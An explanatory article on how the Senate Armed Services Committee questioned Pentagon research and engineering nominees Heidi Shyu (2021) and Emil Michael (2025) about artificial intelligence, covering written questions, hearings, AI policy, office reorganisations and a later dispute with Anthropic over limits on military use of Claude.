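# What defense technology nominees told the Senate Armed Services Committee about AI

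## How the committee questions a technology nominee

The Senate Armed Services Committee examines the president's nominees for senior posts in the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The Constitution requires the Senate's consent for these appointments, and senators ask nominees what they would do in office. Their questions to technology nominees now include artificial intelligence. The emphasis differed between two nominees for Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Heidi Shyu treated trust in AI as a research priority in 2021, while Emil Michael favored rapid adoption in 2025 and later faced disputes over it.

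Senators rarely reject a nominee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Presidential Nominations* (2025), they have sometimes delayed nominees to gain leverage over the executive branch on unrelated matters, and they can influence policy by extracting promises before they consent. The content and wording of those promises are therefore worth reading closely.

### From nomination to vote

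The White House sends each nomination to the Senate in writing, and the Senate refers it to the committee with jurisdiction. Armed Services receives more nominations than any other committee because it handles all military appointments and promotions, about 45,000 in each two-year Congress. Most go through in batches. Each year, a few hundred nominees for high-level posts across the government face an investigation and a public hearing. According to the Congressional Research Service, nominees for policymaking posts are more likely to get close scrutiny and slightly less likely to be confirmed.

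The first substantial record is the set of advance policy questions, a long written questionnaire that the nominee answers before the hearing. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Emil Michael* runs to 45 pages. It opens with questions about the duties of the job, the nominee's qualifications, and how the nominee would work with 26 named officials and organizations. It then covers research, testing, microelectronics, the workforce and many other subjects. The questionnaire covers more subjects than any other stage, and a senator's lack of interest in AI does not keep AI out of it.

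The questions go out under the chairman's name. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Consider the Nominations of* (2026), the official record of a hearing on March 27, 2025, each set carries a note that Chairman Roger Wicker submitted it. Much of the text is the same for different nominees. Troy Meink, the nominee for Secretary of the Air Force, and Michael received identical questions on conflicts of interest, which suggests that committee staff work from a template and add passages suited to each post.

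The answers carry only the nominee's name, but they too show signs of shared drafting. The committee asked both men whether they agreed "without qualification" to recuse themselves if a conflict arose. Both answered the questions before and after this one with a plain yes, but here they gave the same sentence, a promise to comply with the recusal requirements of a particular statute. Two people writing alone would be unlikely to produce the same sentence, so government lawyers or a common preparation team probably supplied it. An advance answer is best read as a position the nominee was willing to sign, and is weaker evidence of how much the nominee knows or what he or she would say unprompted.

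Nominees before the Senate Armed Services Committee read a short statement and then take questions in timed rounds, which on March 27 lasted five minutes per senator. The committee heard four nominees that morning, for posts that ranged from the Air Force to military health care, and its attendance list included all 27 members. The hearing ran from 9:31 to 11:44. A senator who wanted to ask about AI had to use time that could have gone to questions about bombers, shipyards or a base back home, and the nominee could take up much of that time with a general answer.

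Senators can press a nominee for a clearer answer at a hearing, which they can't do with written questions. Dan Sullivan of Alaska wanted Meink to commit to sending four tanker aircraft to a base in his state. Meink first made his answer conditional on the previous secretary having committed to it, then said he would "work to follow through." Sullivan asked whether that was a yes, and Meink said it was. Within seconds, Sullivan had turned a hedged answer into one he could quote back to Meink.

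In the last stage, individual senators submit written questions for the record after the hearing, and the official record includes them with the answers. Wicker gave members two business days to submit them. Michael's set is numbered up to 147, with long stretches from Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts on subjects such as grant cancellations and the military's right to repair its own equipment. Because each question bears its author's name, this stage best shows what a particular senator cares about, including senators in the minority.

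A weakness of this format is that senators cannot follow up on an answer. Warren asked Michael several questions about impoundment, the executive's refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated. He answered five in a row with almost the same two sentences, saying that he would act consistently with the Constitution and the law and take legal advice. Some of the questions were not tailored to Michael either. Mark Kelly of Arizona addressed one to him alone but used the phrase "as you both know." Warren asked him to put repair clauses in the contracts that his "service or component" signs, and Michael replied that, as he understood it, the research and engineering office does not enter into acquisition contracts.

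In all three kinds of record, the useful distinction is between a commitment and a promise to review. A commitment names something the official will do, so senators can later check whether it happened, while a promise to review leaves the outcome open. One answer can contain both. When the committee asked Meink whether an Air Force reorganization had succeeded, he said that he looked forward to a briefing on it and would make his own assessment, which didn't commit him to a view. He then committed to share the results with the committee, so senators could later ask for them. The most common form of a promise to review is "If confirmed, I look forward to learning more." This answer is sometimes reasonable, since a nominee has no access to much of the department's internal information, but it also lets a nominee avoid questions of principle that don't require a briefing.

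The committee then votes. Its rules (Congressional Record, 2025) normally require it to hold a nomination for seven days first. A majority of members must be physically present, and the yes votes in the room must outnumber all the no votes, including those that absent members cast by proxy. The committee can send a nomination to the full Senate favorably, unfavorably or without recommendation. It can also do nothing, which the Congressional Research Service describes as more common than an unfavorable report. Michael's nomination moved quickly. Wicker reported it favorably on April 8, twelve days after the hearing, and the Senate confirmed him on May 14.

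A simple majority can confirm a nominee on the Senate floor. Since 2013 a majority has also been enough to end debate on an executive nominee, and since 2019 most nominees get no more than two further hours of consideration after that vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025), a majority can now confirm many civilian nominees as a group, which once required unanimous consent. The committee stage may be the only time senators examine these nominees individually.

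A nominee's written answer can lead a single senator to delay the nomination with a hold, an objection that makes it harder for the Senate's leaders to bring up the nominee. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defense Nominations Sent to the Senate* reports that Kirsten Gillibrand of New York placed a hold on Jo Ann Rooney, a nominee for under secretary of the Navy, after Rooney submitted a statement of her views on sexual assault in the military.

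### The Pentagon's chief technology officer

The post that Shyu and Michael sought is fairly new. Until 2018, one under secretary oversaw acquisition, technology and logistics, which included both inventing new weapons and buying existing ones. In December 2016 Congress voted to split the job, effective February 1, 2018. The American Institute of Physics's *Heidi Shyu Marching to Confirmation as DOD Technology Chief* explains that lawmakers wanted more attention to groundbreaking technologies and more freedom for risky development work. Congress also ranked the new under secretary third in the department, behind the secretary and deputy secretary, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2024), which links that rank to hopes for faster innovation.

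Section 133a of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering*, requires the president to choose someone with an extensive background in technology, science or engineering and experience managing complex or advanced technological programs. Career military officers must wait seven years after leaving active duty before they can be appointed. The section also makes the under secretary the department's chief technology officer, with authority to set policy for and supervise all defense research and engineering, along with prototyping, experimentation and developmental testing.

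In practice, technology strategy means deciding which fields get attention and money. The under secretary's office keeps the list of critical technology areas and draws up a research roadmap for each. In early 2025 the list had 14 entries, including "trusted AI and autonomy". The under secretary also directs the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research.

Developmental testing gets less attention than operational testing but matters just as much for AI. Engineers do it while they are building a system, to find faults they can fix. Operational testing comes later and establishes whether the system works for troops under realistic conditions. A separate director runs operational testing, and the U.S. Code bars that director from any responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice. So the nominee for the developmental testing post is the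 right person for senators to ask how the department will catch an unreliable AI component before a weapon's design is settled.

### Who was in charge of AI

For most of this period, officials outside the department's research office led the effort to put AI into everyday military use. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) reports that the department set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) under its chief information officer in June 2018. The JAIC was to move AI from development into operational use, beginning with problems such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. It was still the main office for AI adoption when Shyu came before the committee in 2021.

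That December Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary, ordered the creation of a successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose head would report directly to her. The CDAO took on strategy and policy for data and AI, as well as the infrastructure that other parts of the department needed to build their own tools. At the time of Michael's hearing in March 2025, the CDAO led AI adoption and reported to the deputy secretary, while the under secretary whose post Michael was nominated to fill oversaw AI research.

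On August 14, 2025, three months after Michael's confirmation, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the research and engineering office. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Re-alignment to USD(R&E) Accelerates AI Transformation at DoD* (2025) presented the move as a way to speed up AI across the department. The Congressional Research Service called it "an effective demotion" and quoted Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the JAIC, as saying that troops would conclude AI was no longer a priority. Senators had questioned Michael as a future head of research, with the CDAO as one of the 26 entries on his list of working relationships. After the move, he also supervised the adoption of AI.

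The committee has had no chance to question the head of the CDAO as a nominee, because the job does not require Senate confirmation. Hicks created it by memo, and the department's leaders choose who holds it. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin announced that Radha Plumb would be the next chief in a statement that Howard University republished. Vincent (2025) reported the appointment of Douglas Matty that April, and by 2026 the office's *Leadership* page listed Cameron Stanley, who had come from Amazon Web Services. The department's chief information officer, by contrast, holds a Senate-confirmed post (Federal News Network, 2021).

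The official most directly responsible for AI adoption therefore never fills in the committee's questionnaire or has a confirmation hearing, so senators have to question that official's superior. In early 2025 that was Feinberg, who answered both advance questions and questions for the record, according to Senate Armed Services Committee records. Since August 2025 the under secretary has also been that official's superior. Both jobs are so broad that AI is one subject among dozens.

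### What a senator can ask a nominee to uphold

Senators can ask about two specific department policies. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapon systems. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering is one of those who must approve development.

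The department's AI ethical principles, adopted in February 2020, apply to AI more widely, in and out of combat. They call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The most concrete of these is "governable", which means that people must be able to detect unintended behavior and disengage or deactivate a system that shows it.

Neither policy is a statute, and a secretary of defense can rewrite either one without a vote in Congress. A nominee's promise to follow "the law" therefore doesn't cover them. A senator who wants a commitment to keep human judgment in the use of force, or to keep the principles in effect, has to ask for it specifically.

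### The standard pledges and their limits

Every civilian nominee does make one set of firm commitments. At the end of the advance questions the Senate Armed Services Committee put seven to Michael, each with an instruction to answer "with a simple yes or no." He agreed to:

- testify on request;
- provide witnesses, briefings and documents in a timely manner;
- consult the committee about the reasons for any delay or refusal;
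- correct earlier information that proves inaccurate;
- supply records even without a formal committee request;
- reply promptly to individual senators;
- protect from retaliation anyone who talks to the committee.

The presiding senator repeats a shorter version aloud, and the nominees answer together. The Senate's calendar of nominations uses asterisks to mark nominees who have agreed to appear when asked, according to Rybicki, a specialist on Congress who testified to the Senate about the confirmation process.

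These seven pledges concern information, not policy, so an official could keep them all and still abandon every view on AI they gave the committee. The pledges do make it easier for senators to learn of such a change.

The Senate cannot withdraw its consent after confirming an official, but the committee can call the official back to testify, and it regularly does. Shyu returned as a witness before the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 2022, and NTD's *Senate Armed Services Committee Holds Hearing on Pentagon Science, Technology Priorities* (2026) listed Michael for a hearing on May 19 of that year. If an official withholds documents, the committee can issue a subpoena, but its rules require a majority of members to authorize it, so a minority senator who feels misled cannot compel anything alone.

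Members can also direct their frustration with the Pentagon at the next nominee. Fox News reported that senators of both parties used a routine nomination hearing in November 2025 to complain that the Pentagon was not communicating with Congress. Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman and a member of the president's party, told a hearing that the department's policy office had a statutory duty to consult the committee and should meet it, according to his office's *Chairman Wicker Leads SASC Hearing to Consider Four Senior Pentagon Nominations*.

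Legislation is slower but binds the department regardless of who is in office. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, once reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, and senior officials reportedly thought this had limited its influence. Congress ordered the unit's director to report directly to the secretary in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers could consider the same change for the CDAO or ask the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to assess how the department manages AI.

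## Heidi Shyu, 2021: trust in AI as a research priority

Heidi Shyu appeared before the committee on May 25, 2021, as President Biden's nominee for Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. According to AIP, she had trained in mathematics and engineering, held several management posts at Raytheon, and served as the Army's acquisition and technology chief until 2016. Before the hearing, she answered 171 advance policy questions. She mentioned AI in several of her answers, mostly without being asked about it. The committee's questions appear to name AI only once, in the title of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

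### The written answers

Question 13 asked how Shyu would work with the JAIC. She said her office would develop new AI technology to maturity, and the JAIC would field AI that was already mature. Her answer matched the formal roles of the two offices and revealed little about her own views. She did not say how anyone would decide that an AI system was mature enough to hand over, though some of what she volunteered elsewhere bears on that decision.

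In answer 38 she listed trust in AI and machine learning, together with trusted autonomy, as part of "mission assurance," the Pentagon's term for keeping a mission's essential systems working, even under attack. Engineers have to build this kind of trust into a system and show that they have achieved it. A commander can't rely on an image-recognition tool that works in a demonstration but fails when an enemy jams its sensors or feeds it false data.

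Testing can provide evidence for that trust, and Shyu wrote in answer 107 that work remained to be done on testing autonomous systems that use AI. Testers can usually try conventional equipment in a range of conditions and assume that it will behave much the same in similar ones. That assumption is weaker for software that has learned from data, which can fail in a scene that looks ordinary to a person. Retraining the software can also change its behavior and make earlier test results less useful. The under secretary supervises developmental testing, so the problem fell within the job Shyu was seeking.

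In answers 67 and 161, she also mentioned social science research relevant to AI. Engineers need to know how people come to rely on a machine, as well as how often it is correct. Crews may ignore a reliable system because they don't understand it, or follow an unreliable one because it has usually been right.

These answers show what Shyu thought worth studying, but she committed to no testing standard, sum of money or date. She was even more guarded about the department's 11 critical technology areas, then called modernization priorities, which she promised only to review (answers 39 to 42). She also promised to review the joint command-and-control program, an effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services (answer 128).

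Shyu took a clearer position when the committee asked several questions about the tension between open research and foreign interference. AIP reported that she wrote she would continue to promote fundamental research without restrictions on publication or on the participation of foreign nationals, while protecting work on specific military uses. She was vaguer about funding for basic research. She noted that its share of the department's science and technology budget had fallen below 16 percent, although several outside bodies recommended at least 20. She said she would evaluate the matter and might recommend changes. The committee did not ask what evidence of reliability she would require before an autonomous system left her office, a question that could have drawn out a position on AI as clear as her position on open research.

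### Three mentions in a hearing of almost three hours

Shyu appeared at the hearing with Frank Kendall, the nominee for Secretary of the Air Force, and Susanna Blume, the nominee to lead the Pentagon's cost assessment office. The transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of Frank Kendall III* (2021), covers 9:30 to 12:15. Speakers named AI three times, never in a senator's question.

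In his opening statement, James Inhofe of Oklahoma, the committee's senior Republican, said the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, had warned that China would "dominate us, as soon as 2025" if the United States did not change course. He then immediately turned to the number of Chinese stealth fighters. He listed hypersonic weapons, biotechnology and quantum computing as technologies to speed up, but not AI. Chairman Jack Reed of Rhode Island also left out AI when he described Shyu's future duties, giving a similar list with microelectronics added.

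Shyu mentioned AI in her opening statement. She said that keeping existing weapons running took up 70 percent of their total cost, leaving 30 percent for development and procurement, and that the department should try to reverse the ratio. One of the principles she proposed for doing so was investment in emerging technologies "such as artificial intelligences, hypersonics, and synthetic biology." Reed followed up by asking the other two nominees how to control the cost of upkeep, and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut pointed out that her principles did not mention climate change. Nobody asked what the department should buy or build in AI.

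The third mention came in the hearing's only exchange about AI. Inhofe asked Shyu which specific emerging technologies the United States was behind in, or falling behind in, compared with China and Russia. She replied that China's rapid progress was a huge concern, "especially in the area of hypersonics, in space, in AI, in microelectronics." She said the country could "once again become a leader" in these areas if it concentrated on disruptive technologies and Congress protected the funding. Her phrasing implied that the United States had already lost its lead in AI, a striking suggestion from a future chief technology officer. Inhofe said he agreed and ended his turn. He didn't ask how she had reached this judgment or which uses of AI worried her, and she didn't bring up trust or testing.

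Much of the hearing was about aircraft. The word index at the back of the transcript has 16 entries for the F-35 fighter, 14 for the C-130 transport plane and nine for the KC-46 tanker, compared with one for "AI," two for "artificial" and none for "autonomy" or "autonomous." Many senators also asked about local interests, such as an air base in Michigan, a missile-defense radar for Hawaii or the route of nuclear waste through Nevada. Kendall received most of these questions because the Air Force decides where to put its planes.

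However, 16 of the 22 senators who questioned the panel asked Shyu something. They asked about small businesses, budget rules, recruitment, hypersonic weapons, microchips and the right to print spare parts. The recurring theme was the "valley of death," the gap between a working prototype and a funded military program. Shyu explained to Reed that the services plan their budgets two years ahead, so a technology proven today will be two years old before there is money to buy it. A delay of that length is especially harmful in AI, though neither of them said so.

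A few senators asked about related topics. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York cited Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the AI commission that Inhofe quoted, but asked about his view that the military should treat software as a consumable. Shyu agreed and said the department had to develop and test software continuously. Rick Scott of Florida asked about buying products off the shelf, and she praised the Army for ordering thousands of small commercial drones from Skydio. She told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii how an Israeli company had built an unmanned ground vehicle in four months and changed it after soldiers tried it. Both examples were robots, and she talked about the speed and convenience of getting them. Nobody asked how much the robots did on their own or mentioned Directive 3000.09.

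Shyu came closest to the argument from her written answers when Deb Fischer of Nebraska asked whether the department should tolerate more risk. Shyu said that program managers avoid new technology because their careers depend on meeting cost, schedule and performance targets. She proposed testing inventions in realistic conditions so that a manager would "feel more comfortable adopting that technology." This is also a point about trust, though she applied it to technology in general and to the people who buy it.

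Shyu's replies to specific requests depended heavily on how the question was worded. Dan Sullivan of Alaska asked all three nominees to fight for growth of 3 to 5 percent a year in the defense budget. Shyu committed to fighting for research and engineering funds but left out the number. Mark Kelly of Arizona asked whether she would work with him to set up a microelectronics research network that Congress had already authorized. She strongly supported bringing chip production back to the United States, but offered to talk to Kelly about the network once she had looked into the details. She said yes when Sullivan asked her to visit Alaska. She made no promises about AI because no senator had asked her for any.

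Press accounts from that week reflect the same priorities. Nextgov's *Software and startups top priorities for DOD tech chief pick* (2021) listed software and small businesses first and mentioned AI as one of several technologies she wanted the department to buy. AIP also listed AI among her examples. The hearing alone would not have suggested that trust in AI was one of her research priorities.

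### Trusted AI after confirmation

In October 2021, soon after taking office, Shyu publicly presented her top technology priorities. Defense Daily's *Shyu Details Top Technology Priorities, Efforts To Help Small Firms* reports that they included "trusted artificial intelligence" and quantum computing. No committee had asked for this list, so it is some evidence that the priority in her written answers was her own.

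The same article describes these as areas in which the department could draw on commercial innovation. That is consistent with what Shyu had told the committee in May, when she said the department should use what companies had already developed, avoid repeating private research, and spend its own money on military needs that the market doesn't meet. AI involves both commercial technology and unmet military needs. Companies were already building capable systems for their customers, but they had much less reason to find out whether those systems would hold up against an enemy trying to break them.

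In 2022 Shyu replaced the 11 modernization priorities with 14 critical technology areas, including "trusted AI and autonomy." That list was still in use when Emil Michael came before the committee. In her written answers she had promised only to review the old list, but that promise led to a new one. The idea of trusted AI predated Shyu, since the department's ethical principles already included reliability, but she made trust part of the name of an official research priority.

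It is harder to say how AI ranked against her other interests. Mitchell's short profile *Heid Shyu* (2022) puts AI first in a long list of her priorities, but the list is nearly alphabetical, so AI's position means little. When she later appeared before an Armed Services subcommittee as under secretary, she stressed the foundations of research in general. According to ExecutiveGov's *Heidi Shyu Highlights Need for Strong R&D Foundation*, she told senators that "we must make a commitment to science and technology, especially in basic research." As a nominee, she had offered only to evaluate how much the department spent on it.

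### Later nominees for posts under Shyu

Shyu was the second person to hold her post, after Michael Griffin, who took office in 2018, so the committee had little precedent for questioning a chief technology officer about AI. It soon had more chances to ask about AI, when it considered nominees for posts under her.

David Honey, a former Air Force pilot who had spent 14 years at DARPA, was the nominee for deputy under secretary. In the opening questions of its *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. David Honey*, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked how he would work with 14 officials and offices. The list did not include the JAIC, which the committee had asked Shyu about. Honey brought up AI himself, as one of several matters on which the research office would coordinate with the department's chief information officer. His description was accurate but administrative, and he did not say what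 the research should achieve.

Another question to Honey was potentially more useful for overseeing AI. A 2021 defense law required the under secretary to put a senior official in charge of each critical technology, and the committee asked what these officials should do, covering all the technologies in one question. Honey listed their legal duties, which included preparing research roadmaps, reviewing budgets, assessing the workforce and industrial capacity every year, and having intelligence agencies compare American capabilities with those of adversaries. A senator worried about China's progress in AI could therefore ask a particular official for a particular assessment, which is a much firmer basis for oversight than Inhofe's general question to Shyu.

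Aprille Joy Ericsson, a NASA engineer, was the nominee for Assistant Secretary for Science and Technology, a post that Congress created in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Aprille Joy Ericsson*, she said she would oversee advanced materials, biotechnology, quantum science and future wireless networks, four of Shyu's 14 areas, but not AI. She mentioned AI as a field in which the department needed to keep skilled people, but when the committee asked for her highest priorities, she chose quantum technology and hypersonics. She argued that neither had much of a commercial market, so the department had to develop them itself. By that reasoning, AI would rank lower unless the department focused on the parts that companies were neglecting, as Shyu had done with trust.

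In the opening parts of both questionnaires, which cover duties, working relationships and priorities, the committee asked no question that names AI. These parts give no sign that its questions about AI became more specific while Shyu was in office. By contrast, the committee asked Ericsson to explain what the department's hypersonics transition office did, give examples of its value and suggest ways to improve it.

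Senators examined AI in more detail at other hearings. One subcommittee held a hearing on the subject two years before Shyu's nomination, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2019). Another took testimony on military uses of machine learning in April 2023, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A hearing on one subject leaves far more room for technical questions than a confirmation hearing with three nominees, but it gives senators no appointment to approve or reject based on the answers.

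## Emil Michael, 2025: rapid adoption and later disputes

Emil Michael had been chief business officer of Uber and had earlier worked for Defense Secretary Robert Gates. He wrote that he had been involved with more than fifty technology companies. No senator at the hearing questioned whether his career met the legal requirements for the job. He mainly argued that the department should adopt new technology faster. AI was his favorite example of a field in which private companies were far outspending the department.

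### The written answers

The committee gave AI no more attention in its advance questions for Michael than it had in Shyu's case. The phrase "artificial intelligence" appears seven times in the 45-page questionnaire, but only once in a question, as part of the CDAO's title. No question mentions autonomy.

Michael mentioned AI in five of his answers. When the committee asked for his broad priorities, he wrote that the department should take advantage of once-in-a-generation technological leaps. His first example was learning to "leverage and safely deploy" AI to the maximum extent while drawing on private innovation and investment. Asked next which technologies mattered most, he replied that it was hard to say much without access to restricted information, but he named AI first, ahead of autonomous systems, quantum computing, directed energy and hypersonic weapons. The list is not alphabetical,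 so the order may reflect his priorities, although he didn't say he was ranking them.

He did not explain what "safely" meant. It could refer to protection against hackers or to human control over weapons. His answer about commercial products in general was more specific. Michael pointed out that companies often do not design their technology for combat, where an enemy may jam signals or attack networks, and wrote that he would ensure the department's experiments measured whether commercial technology was ready for the battlefield. That is a commitment because the committee could later ask to see the evaluations. It would apply to AI bought from a private developer.

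He promised less in his other answers on AI. He wrote that his office and the CDAO should work closely where their interests overlapped and avoid conflicting efforts, but he did not say which of them should decide whether an AI system was ready for use. He promised to review the 14 critical technology areas and put "the right amount of weight behind each area." In an answer about missile defense, he said he planned to review the use of AI in developing weapons.

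### Text shared with Shyu

In the remaining answer that mentioned AI, Michael wrote that the department "still has work to do" before its test processes could properly assess new capabilities such as AI-enabled autonomous systems. Shyu had submitted the same sentence, word for word, four years earlier. It describes the Adaptive Acquisition Framework, purchasing procedures that the department introduced in 2020, as new.

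Both nominees also misspelled DARPA as "DAPRA" in the same passage. They are very unlikely to have made the same typo independently, though they might have independently used the same stock phrase about testing. Staff in the research and engineering office probably adapt earlier nominees' answers for the next nominee.

Michael's answers also contradict each other, which suggests that more than one person drafted them. One answer correctly includes trusted AI and autonomy among the 14 critical technology areas, but another lists autonomous systems among the subjects the office studies outside those areas.

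The shared sentence is therefore weak evidence that either nominee cared about testing AI. It is better evidence of what the office's staff thought, or had once thought. Shyu showed her own interest after confirmation by listing trusted AI among her public priorities. Michael didn't discuss AI testing at his hearing, but he submitted the sentence as his own answer, so a senator could still ask him what he had done about the problem.

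His own views are easier to see in passages that draw on his career. He wrote that chief technology officers in private companies constantly make hard tradeoffs between feasibility, capability and speed, and that the same habit would change the department's culture. He also wrote that leaders should take bets that may fail and stop the failures "with haste." He made the same point in almost the same words in his prepared statement for the hearing, so speed and a tolerance for failure were evidently his own themes.

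### More talk of AI at the hearing

In 2021, Jack Reed left AI out when he listed the technologies Shyu would oversee. On March 27, 2025, as the committee's senior Democrat, he put AI first among the investments Michael would manage. Reed said that for the United States to keep its technological lead over China and Russia, Michael would have to argue for such investments even while the department dealt with more immediate needs.

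Michael did not mention AI in his opening statement. He called for "innovation at speed," which he said required the department to take more risks and stop failing projects. He also wanted private companies to bear more responsibility for their failures. He said every enterprise now had to pursue technological innovation, and had to do so "at full speed."

Speakers named AI seven times at Michael's hearing, according to the hearing record, compared with three at Shyu's. Michael himself named it three times, each time without being asked about it. Two other mentions had little to do with his job. Angus King of Maine said he had just used AI to work out the Space Force's share of the defense budget, and Tommy Tuberville of Alabama told the nominee for the health post that AI could reduce medical costs.

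King had earlier asked Michael whether he would support research in companies, government and universities. Michael said he would, and gave AI as an example. He said private companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in it, far more than the department, and that the department "should be leveraging that in some way."

He made the same argument when Tuberville asked how the military could keep good engineers from leaving for private companies. Michael first said that researchers would be more motivated if their successes were publicized and reached production quickly. He then said the government should do the basic research that companies couldn't profit from, instead of duplicating the AI research they were already paying for, and should get the results out of the laboratory faster. Shyu had argued much the same, but in her written answers she identified trust as a subject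 for military research. Michael didn't identify any part of AI research that companies were neglecting.

A department that buys most of its AI from companies still needs its own experts to judge the products. Reed raised a related issue when he asked what Michael would do about the dismissal of technical staff without cause. Michael replied that the department should honor its researchers and give them important missions, but he did not say whether he would try to stop the dismissals. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii later asked in writing how he would protect critical technical staff from mass firings, and he said he looked forward to learning more about the workforce's challenges.

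In the only question that named AI, Ted Budd of North Carolina asked Michael how he would keep American innovations, including AI, quantum technology and the next generation of combat aircraft, out of unfriendly hands. Michael said this was one of the most important things he would work on. He cited Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, and Chinese infiltration of university programs. He argued that a rival that stole American research could build on it and skip 80 percent of the cost. He said the country had to prevent such theft and also stop relying on Chinese supply chains. His answer covered all advanced technology, and he did not discuss how to protect AI models in particular.

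Mark Kelly of Arizona asked whether shipbuilders could learn from private industry. Michael suggested using AI to trace materials through supply chains and to schedule labor efficiently. The department, he said, should be "borrowing that technology or buying it, or building it ourselves." The difference between those options later mattered a great deal, but Kelly did not pursue it and moved on to the commercial maritime industry.

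The hearing also briefly covered autonomous weapons. Gary Peters of Michigan asked Troy Meink, the Air Force nominee, how he would speed up the purchase of autonomous aircraft to operate alongside tankers. Meink said he had not yet received a detailed briefing on them. They discussed procurement and how the aircraft would fit into the force, but not which decisions the aircraft could make without a person. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the department's AI ethical principles came up at the hearing.

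Several senators were more concerned that morning about senior officials' use of Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss strikes on Yemen. The hearing was the committee's first since those discussions were disclosed. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan asked Michael Duffey, the acquisition nominee, about Signal and did not question Emil Michael. Kelly used part of his time to explain why the messages could have endangered pilots.

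### The questions for the record

Dan Sullivan of Alaska asked about autonomy in more detail after the hearing. He referred to a "hellscape" plan, the American Pacific commander's idea for using large numbers of unmanned systems. He asked how the department could put autonomous software into its older weapons, which he called "jailbreaking" them. Michael replied that the war in Ukraine had shown that such upgrades could be effective and were often the cheapest option. He wrote that the department should use new approaches to upgrade old systems wherever possible and prioritize asking for any additional legal authority it needed.

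Sullivan also asked Michael how he would speed up the development and deployment of autonomous weapons. Michael said he expected to drive the existing work "further and faster." He described experiments that would show whether the technology was feasible and useful to troops, and help the services work out how to use it together. He did not say how the department would test for unsafe behavior or preserve human judgment over the use of force, and Sullivan had not asked about either. Sullivan treated delay as the main problem, and Michael agreed.

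Mike Rounds of South Dakota asked for specific actions to speed up the purchase of software, especially for autonomous weapons. Michael committed to "swift action" to promote a culture of agile software acquisition, in which the department would buy and improve software in short cycles. A senator would find it hard to check whether a culture had changed, and Michael named no autonomous weapon program, deadline or number of projects.

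Kirsten Gillibrand of New York noted that the administration was interested in shortening the list of critical technology areas and asked which technologies belonged on it. Michael didn't name any, but he went further than he had in his advance answers, saying he would review the list "from first principles" and would not hesitate to shorten or lengthen it. He also said he would want feedback from universities before acting.

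The list can influence private spending as well as the department's own research. Michael wrote in his advance answers that the Office of Strategic Capital, which uses federal financing to attract private investment, works with investment funds that must put a significant portion of their money into the critical technology areas. Removing a technology from the list could therefore make it less attractive to some investors.

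Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts asked Michael about conflicts of interest. She wanted him to stay out of particular matters involving his former employers and clients for at least four years, and to accept no job or payment from a defense contractor for four years after leaving the department. He replied that he would follow federal ethics rules and the ethics agreement he had signed on March 10. When she asked whether he would sell any defense contractor stock he owned, he referred her to that agreement.

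These questions did not single out AI companies, but they would cover one with a defense contract. It was less clear whether they covered a stake in an AI developer that had not yet sold anything to the department. Such a stake mattered because Michael wanted the department to rely more on private AI, and his decisions could help determine which companies became contractors.

### From nominee to head of AI adoption

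The CDAO moved under Michael in August 2025, giving him more authority over AI than the committee had questioned him about. In November he cut the critical technology areas from 14 to six. He had told Gillibrand he might shorten the list, so the cut should not have surprised the committee. The new list had "applied artificial intelligence" in place of "trusted AI and autonomy," dropping Shyu's word "trusted." The new name reflected the emphasis on use throughout his testimony, but it does not prove that the office stopped working on reliability.

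### The Anthropic dispute

Michael's approach depended on private companies supplying AI on terms the department could accept. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

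Michael returned to the Senate on May 19, 2026, for a hearing that NTD described as a review of science and technology priorities in the fiscal 2027 defense request. Kelly and Slotkin questioned the designation. At Michael's confirmation hearing, Kelly had asked him about shipyards and Slotkin had asked no questions.

The government's case in court rested on Anthropic's control over its own models. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government considered the company's ability to influence them a security risk. The worry has some force, because a supplier that can alter or restrict a model after the military has come to depend on it has some power over military operations, whatever its intentions. A commander would want to know before a mission that the software will keep working.

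However, many software companies can change their products after a sale, so this argument could apply to far more suppliers than Anthropic. The department could also have declined to buy Claude without declaring the company a risk. The designation is easier to defend if Anthropic posed a particular danger than if the department was punishing it for insisting on limits.

Courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's security argument. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

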